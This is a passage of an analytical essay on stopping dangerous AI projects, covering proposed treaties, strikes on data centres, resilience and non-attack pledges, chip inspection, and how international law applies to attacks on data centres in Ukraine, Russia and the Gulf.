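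The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train across scattered sites. Members would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a determined government to follow. But millions of people have at least basic AI skills, and a strike cannot undo a published discovery. Another *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares's work, on the forum LessWrong, supports preparing for such a treaty but says it has no long-term answer for consumer GPUs and decentralised projects.

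A strike would therefore work best against a large project at one site in a country that could not buy more chips. It would probably achieve little against a project that could already run on a few thousand chips in scattered buildings.

### Whether the fighting would stay limited

Members of the draft treaty would promise not to treat a proper enforcement strike as an act of aggression. But the most likely target would be a country outside the treaty, which would have made no such promise.

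Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, building a secret data centre with stolen chips. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end its government, but he would accept the risk of one.

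He wants states to announce all this in advance because misunderstood threats have started wars. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness. A reader objected in the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, who convinced him that the British were bluffing. If that is right, clearer wording might not have helped. A leader who thinks superintelligence is harmless may likewise refuse to believe that anyone would risk nuclear war to stop it.

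North Korea depends on China for most of its trade, so it would have to take a joint threat from China and the United States much more seriously than one from the United States alone. This is an advantage of a ban over MAIM, in which the two great powers threaten each other.

Past attacks on nuclear facilities are only partly reassuring as precedents. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's TIME essay pointed out that the attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not lead to war, but that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The 2025 Israeli and US campaign against Iran ended after 12 days, but by March 2026 Iran was at war with both countries again and was bombing data centres in the Gulf.

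The coalition could not safely use force against its own leading members, for the same reasons that make MAIM dangerous between nuclear powers. Smaller countries would be safer to attack, but most can't run a frontier AI project without imported chips, so the coalition's members could usually stop them by refusing to sell them chips.

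## Reducing the incentive to attack through resilience, restraint and inspection

MAIM and the proposed ban both rely on the threat of an attack. A government can also give its rivals less reason to attack by making its AI industry harder to cripple, exchanging promises of restraint or letting inspectors check what it is doing.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) uses Fearon's 1995 theory of war to explain why rivals might fight over AI when a deal would leave both better off. Fearon argued that rational governments go to war because they hide their true strength and resolve from each other, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Delaney thinks the lack of trust is the greater danger as a state approaches superintelligence. A state about to become far stronger than its rivals can promise to treat them well, but nothing would force it to keep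 its word.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller designed their "AGI Rideout" strategy to get the United States safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. It is not a plan to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less, and to develop defences against weapons that rivals may build with the help of AI.

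In an earlier chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller listed what an attacker might target: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people ranging from researchers to investors. A defender can shoot down missiles, hide or strengthen the targets, or keep duplicates, some in allied countries. But an attacker will look for whatever is still exposed, so protecting every data centre achieves much less if one unprotected factory makes all the chips.

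Resilience can deter a strike by reducing the delay it would cause. Suppose a government values each month of delay to a rival's project at 10 points, and expects retaliation for a missile strike to do it 60 points of harm. A strike that delayed the project by 12 months would be worth 120 points, so the government would attack. If the rival's backup sites cut the delay to four months, the strike would be worth only 40 points, which is less than the harm from retaliation, so the government would not attack.

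Cheap attacks are harder to deter. A cyber-attack that costs 2 and has a 30% chance of causing a one-month delay has an expected benefit of 3, so it is still worth trying. Mueller acknowledges that deterrence by denial works poorly when an attempt costs almost nothing. Resilience therefore deters missile attacks better than cyber-attacks, though it limits the damage from both.

If a government thinks the last few months of the race will decide everything, even a short delay to a rival might seem worth a war. Rideout includes defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons because a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader.

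*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blog review, points to a tension in Frelinger and Mueller's plan. They doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but want a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to counter them. The two tasks are different, since a new weapon usually has to go through production and testing, which spies may see. But a new method of hacking might give no such warning.

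### Whether protection looks like preparation to race

The same review warns that Beijing could see stronger American defences as "breakout preparation". Mueller is less worried, because most measures that protect an AI industry, such as keeping spare electrical transformers, add little to a country's power to attack.

That reasoning works for ordinary weapons but less well for superintelligence. If China feared that an American project would leave it powerless, a data centre it could not disable would be threatening even if it housed no weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposed MAIM, argues against heavy protection for this reason. Mueller accepts that a country can't maximise its protection and also stay vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

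Backups for hospitals and banks, or better ways to identify hackers, should cause less alarm than other measures because they would be useful even if nobody were trying to build superintelligence. A secret hall of training chips inside a mountain is much harder to explain in those terms. Rideout also requires owners to pay for protection in advance and perhaps accept slower research. American companies may refuse if they don't believe an attack is likely.

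### Mazarr's promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States could make its promise official doctrine, be more open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

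He calls the whole plan "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the promises, it includes better intelligence about AI projects abroad and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He considers the most important part to be a national effort to withstand attacks and accidents. The United States would also keep the ability to retaliate, so that nobody could expect to attack its AI industry without consequences.

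Neither country would have to stop developing AI, which makes the plan easier to accept than a ban. But a country could keep every promise in it while racing to superintelligence. Mazarr accepts this because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. He also thinks much of the danger will come from criminals, terrorists and accidents, which bombing another country's data centres would not prevent.

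However, his plan to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry conflicts with his aim of learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each side would know less about the other.

Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work. The temptation to break them would be greatest near the end of a race. Suppose peace is worth 3 a year to each country. A surprise attack would be worth 10 to the attacker in the first year, but the resulting hostility would reduce the value of each later year to 1. If *δ* is the chance each year that the rivalry continues into the next, keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and breaking it is worth 10 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Keeping it is better only if *δ* is more than 7/9, or about 78%, so a government that saw an even chance of the race ending within a year would attack.

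If the two countries faced this choice only once, with no future relationship to protect, they would be in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both keep the promise than if both break it, but each gains by breaking it whatever the other does, so both break it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI, to a model of the race, and these dangers could make cooperation possible.

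Secret sabotage makes cheating even more attractive, because the victim may blame faulty equipment and keep its own promise. Mueller suggests rewards that continue only while the other side behaves well. For example, the United States could allow joint research between American and Chinese companies and end it after an attack. That would help only if American investigators could identify the attacker.

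Leaders' beliefs about the AI race may matter as much as their promises. Mueller argues that leaders who expect a rival's AGI to threaten their country's survival could be tempted to attack, whether or not they are right about the technology. Governments could calm such fears by not exaggerating what AGI will do, but AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it to investors.

### What inspectors could check

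Inspectors could check where the chips are, how much power they use and what kind of work they are doing. Location is the easiest to check. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could start such visits now, but that the visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

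A chip could also prove its rough location remotely by answering a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than five milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and visits as invasive but well established. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

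Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but they can't show that it comes from an AI data centre, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

The type of work is the hardest to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could log everything its chips do, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs to verify the log. The owner would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. This would require very thorough checking. In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 would still allow about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at the speed assumed for the draft treaty. In two months, the owner could exceed the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>.

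Another method is to divide the chips into small groups, perhaps of 128 each, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. The groups could still send text to users, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code.

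However, this would do little to stop automated AI research. AI agents that plan experiments and write code are running inference, and their output is text. To detect them, inspectors would have to read that text or examine the experiments.

### What could stay hidden

Inspectors can only visit sites that they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how the outward signs of a data centre fade as it gets smaller:

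| Size in H100s | Approximate power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. That is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies probably do better. But the test did not include owners who were trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed cluster of even 100,000 H100s. In one count, researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but still leave about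 a million unaccounted for.

AI research may need very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so reaching the frontier would eventually require more chips, which would make a project easier to find.

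Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss, and Scher suggests rewarding them and offering them and their families asylum. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. But this safeguard would be weaker if a project used AI systems instead of researchers, because fewer people might talk.

### Openness to inspectors and secrecy from spies

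Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating may also be able to steal secrets. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this makes AI much harder to inspect than nuclear power. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. But the same AI model may serve a company's customers and an army's planners, so checking it properly could expose both commercial and military secrets.

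Even a simple count of chips can be dangerous, because an attacker could use the list of their locations to choose targets. A company that followed the SL5 standard would also try to keep foreign visitors and their equipment away from its most valuable models.

Technology could reduce the conflict. Scher describes an AI reviewer that would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Both sides would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with the reviewer, which is difficult because backdoors are hard to find. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Most such tools were years from being ready when Scher and Thiergart reviewed them in 2024. They argue that more physical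 access can often make up for missing technology, but the owners worry most about physical access.

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to agree to give military AI systems distinctive hardware or markings, so that others can tell them apart from civilian ones. They would give up on inspecting AI models in general. Telling military systems apart might make an arms race easier to follow, but it wouldn't reveal a civilian laboratory close to superintelligence.

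### A rumour about a remote site

Suppose a satellite photographs a new 50-megawatt building beside a dam in a remote part of a rival country, and an informant says that thousands of AI agents have begun doing AI research there without human help.

A government that had invested in resilience could put its defences on alert, check its backups and work faster on countermeasures before deciding whether the rumour was true. This would be a good response if the research took years to produce a dangerous advantage, but well-protected data centres at home would do little to help if it took three months.

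Under Mazarr's plan, the government would also have promised not to bomb the building, and that promise could prevent a war over a false rumour. The government could ask the rival for an explanation, but the rival would deny the rumour whether or not it was true. The research would not break the rival's promise, so the government would have no violation to complain about.

Of these approaches, only inspection could show that the rumour is false. Suppose 20% of such rumours are true, and inspectors would find evidence in 80% of the true cases but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the false ones. If they found nothing, the chance that the rumour was true would fall to about 5%. If they reported evidence, it would rise to 67%, and a state that attacked on that basis would still have a one-in-three chance of bombing a harmless site.

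Those figures hold only if the rival lets the inspectors in and doesn't prepare for them. With a day's notice, it couldn't remove 50,000 chips, but it could stop the agents and delete their files. It might also refuse a visit to protect an ordinary military secret. Members of the treaty banning chemical weapons can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but none has ever demanded one.

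Resilience is the best place to start, because a government can build it without a rival's agreement and it helps even when nobody can check a rumour. A promise not to attack is easy to make and could give inspectors time to work, but a frightened government probably wouldn't keep it for long without some evidence.

A temporary shutdown might provide that evidence when a full inspection is unacceptable. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners switch off any chips whose work inspectors can't verify. The rival could shut down the site by the dam while the two governments talked, and satellites could be used to check for heat from its cooling equipment. The rival would lose some computing time but wouldn't have to show anyone its models or code.

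## When the law permits an attack on a data centre

A government that wants to attack a data centre has to comply with two bodies of law. The UN Charter governs whether it may use force against another country. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs what it may hit once fighting has begun, and applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Russia's invasion of Ukraine broke the Charter, so Russia had no right to bomb anything in Kyiv, but a data centre there could still be a legitimate target under the law of war. Ukraine has the right to defend itself, but it can still break the law of war by bombing a civilian site in Russia.

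### Self-defence and preventive force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that openly threatened to bomb a rival's data centre, as MAIM may require, would therefore break the Charter by making the threat, unless the bombing would be lawful.

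The Security Council can authorise force against anything it considers a threat to international peace. It has already declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat, and could declare the same of a dangerous AI project. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the Council will not authorise a strike on an American or Chinese data centre. It could authorise a strike on one in a smaller country if none of the five vetoed it.

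Without the Security Council's approval, an attacker has to rely on self-defence. Some lawyers read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think a state must wait until it is attacked. Many others accept that it may strike first if an attack is imminent. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

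A preventive strike is harder to justify because the enemy may never attack, and there is still time to try sanctions or negotiation. Almost any powerful country could become dangerous one day, so a right to prevent distant threats would permit many wars.

Israel defended its 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States voted for the resolution only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The resolution noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections. A government could therefore argue that Osirak is a poor precedent for judging an attack on an AI project that had been closed to inspectors through years of diplomacy. The Council did not condemn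 Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, but this is weak evidence that states thought the strike lawful, because Israel did not admit the attack and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

The best legal argument for attacking a superintelligence project is that there may be no later chance to stop it. When the American and British governments decide whether an attack is imminent, they already consider whether this is their last opportunity to act. But they developed this approach for enemies, such as terrorist groups, who already intended to attack. A company training a model that its government might someday use for conquest is a very different case.

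The case for self-defence is even weaker if the fear is that the developer will lose control of its AI, because no state is planning an attack. International law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers, but it cannot excuse breaking the most fundamental rules, which lawyers generally take to include the ban on aggression. MIRI's draft treaty would not solve the problem either, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it, and Article 103 gives the UN Charter priority over other treaties.

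### When a cyber-attack counts as force

The Charter does not mention cyber-attacks. Most governments that have published a view compare the effects of a cyber-attack with those of physical force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, takes the same approach. Its first edition reports that contributors agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, because it broke centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack, the more serious category that gives the victim a right of self-defence. The United States is unusual in holding that any unlawful use of force gives the victim that right.

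Applied to AI developers, this approach gives roughly the following results:

| Operation | Likely status under the Charter |
|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Espionage, not force |
| Corrupting a training run without damaging hardware | Probably not force, but disputed if the losses are very large |
| Permanently destroying thousands of chips | Probably force, and possibly an armed attack |
| Causing an explosion that kills staff | Force, and probably an armed attack |

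France and the Netherlands have said that a cyber operation might count as a use of force even if it causes no physical damage. A hack that ruined a billion-dollar training run could qualify, though no court has decided such a case.

A hack that does not amount to a use of force may still be illegal, for instance because it coerces another government over its own affairs. The victim state can then take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts, such as hacking back, meant to make the other state stop. It cannot use force in response, so if China stole an American model, the United States could not lawfully bomb the data centre where China was running the copy.

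### What makes a data centre a military objective

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets two tests for a military objective. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must "make an effective contribution to military action". Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian, and deliberately attacking it is prohibited.

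The protocol binds Russia and Ukraine, which have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but the same definition binds them as customary law, the rules that states consistently follow because they believe the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the definition customary in civil wars too, according to *Military objectives* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

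An ordinary data centre usually becomes a military objective through its use or its purpose, which means its intended future use. According to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in March 2026, it is enough that a site stores military intelligence, supports the planning of operations or runs military AI. Storing personnel files for the US Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers would not be enough. Nor would a contract between an army and a cloud company, since the army's work may be done in a different building.

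The advantage from an attack has to be military. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, stresses in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that neither economic damage nor general pressure on the enemy to stop fighting counts. The United States takes a broader view than most countries and would allow attacks on industries that pay for the enemy's war, such as oil exports. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, examines this argument in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate*. A profitable cloud company could be said to sustain a war, but Schmitt rejects the argument because the same could be said of nearly every productive business.

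Specialists disagree about whether a data centre is a lawful target when its contents are backed up elsewhere. Just Security argues that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives a definate advantage, though a limited one. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu think the advantage might be too small to make the site a target. Their view seems right when an army can switch to another copy at once, but if switching takes hours, the interruption could matter a great deal during a battle.

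Ukrainian officials said Russia's 2022 hack of the satellite company Viasat had no tactical effect because their forces had other networks ready, according to a Lieber Institute article on the Ukrainian defence ministry's legal views. But whether an attack is lawful depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, and Russia may not have known how good the backups were.

An attacker who is in doubt must presume that a site is civilian. Suppose an army uses one of a cloud company's ten data centres and its enemy doesn't know which. If the enemy picks one at random, it has a 90% chance of hitting a civilian site. The law sets no required level of certainty, and commanders may consider the target's value and the harm a mistake would do, but a 10% chance of being right would be far too low.

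### Buildings with military and civilian customers

The law has no separate category for "dual-use" data centres, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, military use of part of a facility can make all of it a military objective. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest remains civilian if an attacker can identify and hit only the part in military use. The disagreement matters little for a drone strike, which can't pick out one rack, but it could matter for a cyber-attack. Lawyers on both sides agree that on a campus with separate buildings, the attacker must assess each one individually.

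Countries also disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to civilian servers in a building that has become a military objective. If an army uses five of a building's 100 rooms, the American and Israeli view is that the attacker can ignore damage to the other 95, but not harm to the people inside or to the building next door. The ICRC thinks the attacker must weigh the loss of those 95 rooms against the military advantage, and look for a less destructive method. If a hack could disable the army's servers just as well, the attacker would have to use it instead of a bomb.

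The defending government must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from the effects of attacks. Just Security suggests keeping military work out of commercial data centres, putting it in a separate building or, if neither is practical, not mixing it with health or banking data. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon makes self-contained, movable ones for the Pentagon. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime choices about where to put data centres may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. Even if a government neglects this duty, its enemy must still obey the rules on attacks.

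SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, thinks data centres should never be lawful targets. Current law gives them no such immunity, and if it did, armies would probably abuse the immunity by moving their most important systems into protected buildings.

### Hospitals, payments and lost services

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions, such as attacking when fewer people are in the building. Judges at the International Criminal Court applied the proportionality rule to Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity system when they issued arrest warrants in 2024. They found that even where a power plant might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, according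 to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP.

Harm counts even if it happens far from the building, as long as the attacker could have foreseen it. If a hospital loses its patient records and people die as a result, those deaths count. A payment failure usually doesn't count unless it causes physical harm. Just Security applies this to people in Dubai who could not reach their bank accounts, and concludes that their loss of access would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. Specialists have not settled whether a system failure with no physical consequences counts as harm.

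This leaves out much of the damage from the 2026 strikes. If a city went without card payments for a week, that might legally count as an inconvenience.

An attacker can also say that it did not know which services a data centre hosted, since cloud companies keep this secret. That excuse is fairly good for a small, specialised site but much weaker for a general cloud region that serves a whole country, because any competent planner would expect its customers to include some hospitals.

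### Whether data are a protected object

Servers are objects, so the law protects civilian ones. After more than a decade of talks, states still disagree about whether it also protects the files on them (UNIDIR, 2026). Israel and many specialists say it does not, because an object has to be tangible. France considers the content of civilian data protected. The ICRC argues that the law would fail in its purpose if it let armies delete essential civilian records.

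Whether data count as an object matters most for hacks that leave the hardware intact. If they don't, an army that wiped a country's pension records might not break the rule against attacking civilian objects. The same goes for altering the weights of an AI model that a welfare office relied on. Treating data as an object would also affect bombings, because the attacker would have to count lost files as damage. In the strikes on Amazon and Yandex, that would have included all the data the two companies could not recover.

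Treating data as an object would not protect all of it, because files with a military use could then be lawful targets. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* considers three kinds of data that an army might want to delete or corrupt: military data, essential civilian records and enemy propaganda.

There is also dispute over which wartime hacks count as attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* notes that spying is not an attack, but that the International Criminal Court has no agreed definition of an attack. When the court's appeal judges considered the question in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia leader, they wrote four separate opinions.

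### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Customary law governs Iran's strikes because Iran has not joined the protocol. Iran's stated aim in March was to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy forces. That weakens its legal case, because an attacker must establish that a site is a military objective before bombing it.

Nobody has publicly shown that any armed force was using the sites. Just Security notes that American rules normally require military data to stay in the United States or on American bases, so storing it in an Amazon building in the Gulf would have needed special permission. It says American forces are more likely to have used the sites to run AI, because shorter distances mean shorter delays. If they did, the sites could have been lawful targets.

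Just Security concludes that the public facts are not enough for a definite verdict. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) agrees that data centres supporting military AI may qualify as military objectives in some circumstances.

The evidence suggests that the March strikes were unlawful. RUSI's analysts think Iran probably did not know whose work the sites were hosting. If so, the law required it to presume they were civilian. But to convict a commander of a war crime, prosecutors would need to show what he knew and intended. The missile strike on Bahrain in July is harder to judge, because this time Iran named a specific military use, American intelligence, and may have had evidence that it did not publish. The most useful missing facts are who was using each building on the day and what Iran's commanders had seen.

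### The Ukrainian sites

Russia says the data centres it hit were processing intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. If that were true of a particular site, the site would make an effective contribution to military action. But Russia has published no proof, and it needs evidence for each site because, as Schmitt explains, an attacker can't declare a whole industry or network to be a military objective.

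A telecoms company that carries army traffic is a plausible target, but a small web host is much less so. Attacking even a site that did military work may have offered Russia little advantage, since Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University.

Russia should have counted the people in and around the office buildings that house many of these sites. It should also have considered anyone likely to die because a strike cut off air-raid warnings, if it could have foreseen that effect. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Ukraine keeps the location of equipment secret and Russia has not said what it knew.

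### The Yandex sites

Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex retaliation. Article 52(1) of the protocol prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres do not entitle Ukraine to hit civilian ones in Russia. Ukraine may have meant "retaliation" politically, and the strikes could still be lawful if the sites were used for military work. Ukraine would need to show this separately for each of the three Yandex sites.

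Ukraine does not appear to have confirmed any military use of the data centres it struck. Marko Milanovic and Schmitt examine both countries' reasons in Just Security's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026). ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, reports that they think Ukraine's strikes may be unlawful because it has not given this confirmation. The outlet has an interest in stressing that part of their argument, but that part is consistent with Ukraine's public statements.

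Ukraine faced a similar question in July, when it bombed warehouses belonging to the Russian online retailer Wildberries. President Zelensky said the warehouses were supplying drone parts. Schmitt reasoned that this would make them lawful targets if it was true. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* points out that Schmitt took the claim at face value. There is no comparable public claim about Yandex.

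DIESL found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector internet domains appear to depend directly on Yandex. This suggests limited government use, but an army could rent Yandex's servers without its website showing any link to the company. Military use of Yandex's AI supercomputers would be stronger grounds for an attack, but there is no public evidence of it.

The harm to civilians was widespread but mostly not physical. Meduza reported that nobody was injured in the first strike, at Sasovo. Frozen accounts and a lack of taxis would probably not count in the proportionality calculation. The failure of services that help people with diabetes monitor their blood sugar would count if it made someone ill and Ukraine could have foreseen that illness.

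### A rival's training cluster with no military use

A peacetime attack on a rival's training cluster would have to comply with both the UN Charter and the law of war, which applies from the first strike. The Charter is probably the greater obstacle. But if the United States and China were already at war over something else, such as Taiwan, the attack's legality would depend on whether the cluster was a military objective. Only China has joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so customary law would govern fighting between them.

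The cluster could qualify as a military objective only through its purpose. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the site for military ends. The ability to convert it is not enough. By this standard, a cluster training a commercial chatbot is a civilian object, even if the finished model could also be used to plan air strikes.

Alcala and Nasu would allow more attacks, arguing that a data centre may be a military objective before any armed force uses it and that a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of the enemy's intent. They also think very powerful computers could qualify because of their capabilities. Nearly all large AI clusters could run military software, so this reasoning, taken far enough, would make them all potential targets. Alcala and Nasu limit that risk by insisting that an attack must still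 offer a definite military advantage, which they say may be absent if the enemy has other computers it could use.

An attacker would struggle to meet that condition during training. Developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do, so the advantage of stopping its training would be largely speculative. Once training has finished, the cluster may no longer matter. Just Security points out that a data centre does not become a target because it once trained a military model. The attacker would have a much better case if the enemy's armed forces had ordered the model, set a date for using it and needed that particular cluster to finish it.

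Proportionality might be the easiest rule to satisfy, because a remote training campus has few staff and may serve no hospitals. The attacker would still need to know who else was using the chips and whether the enemy had a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere, since such a checkpoint would reduce the military advantage of the attack.
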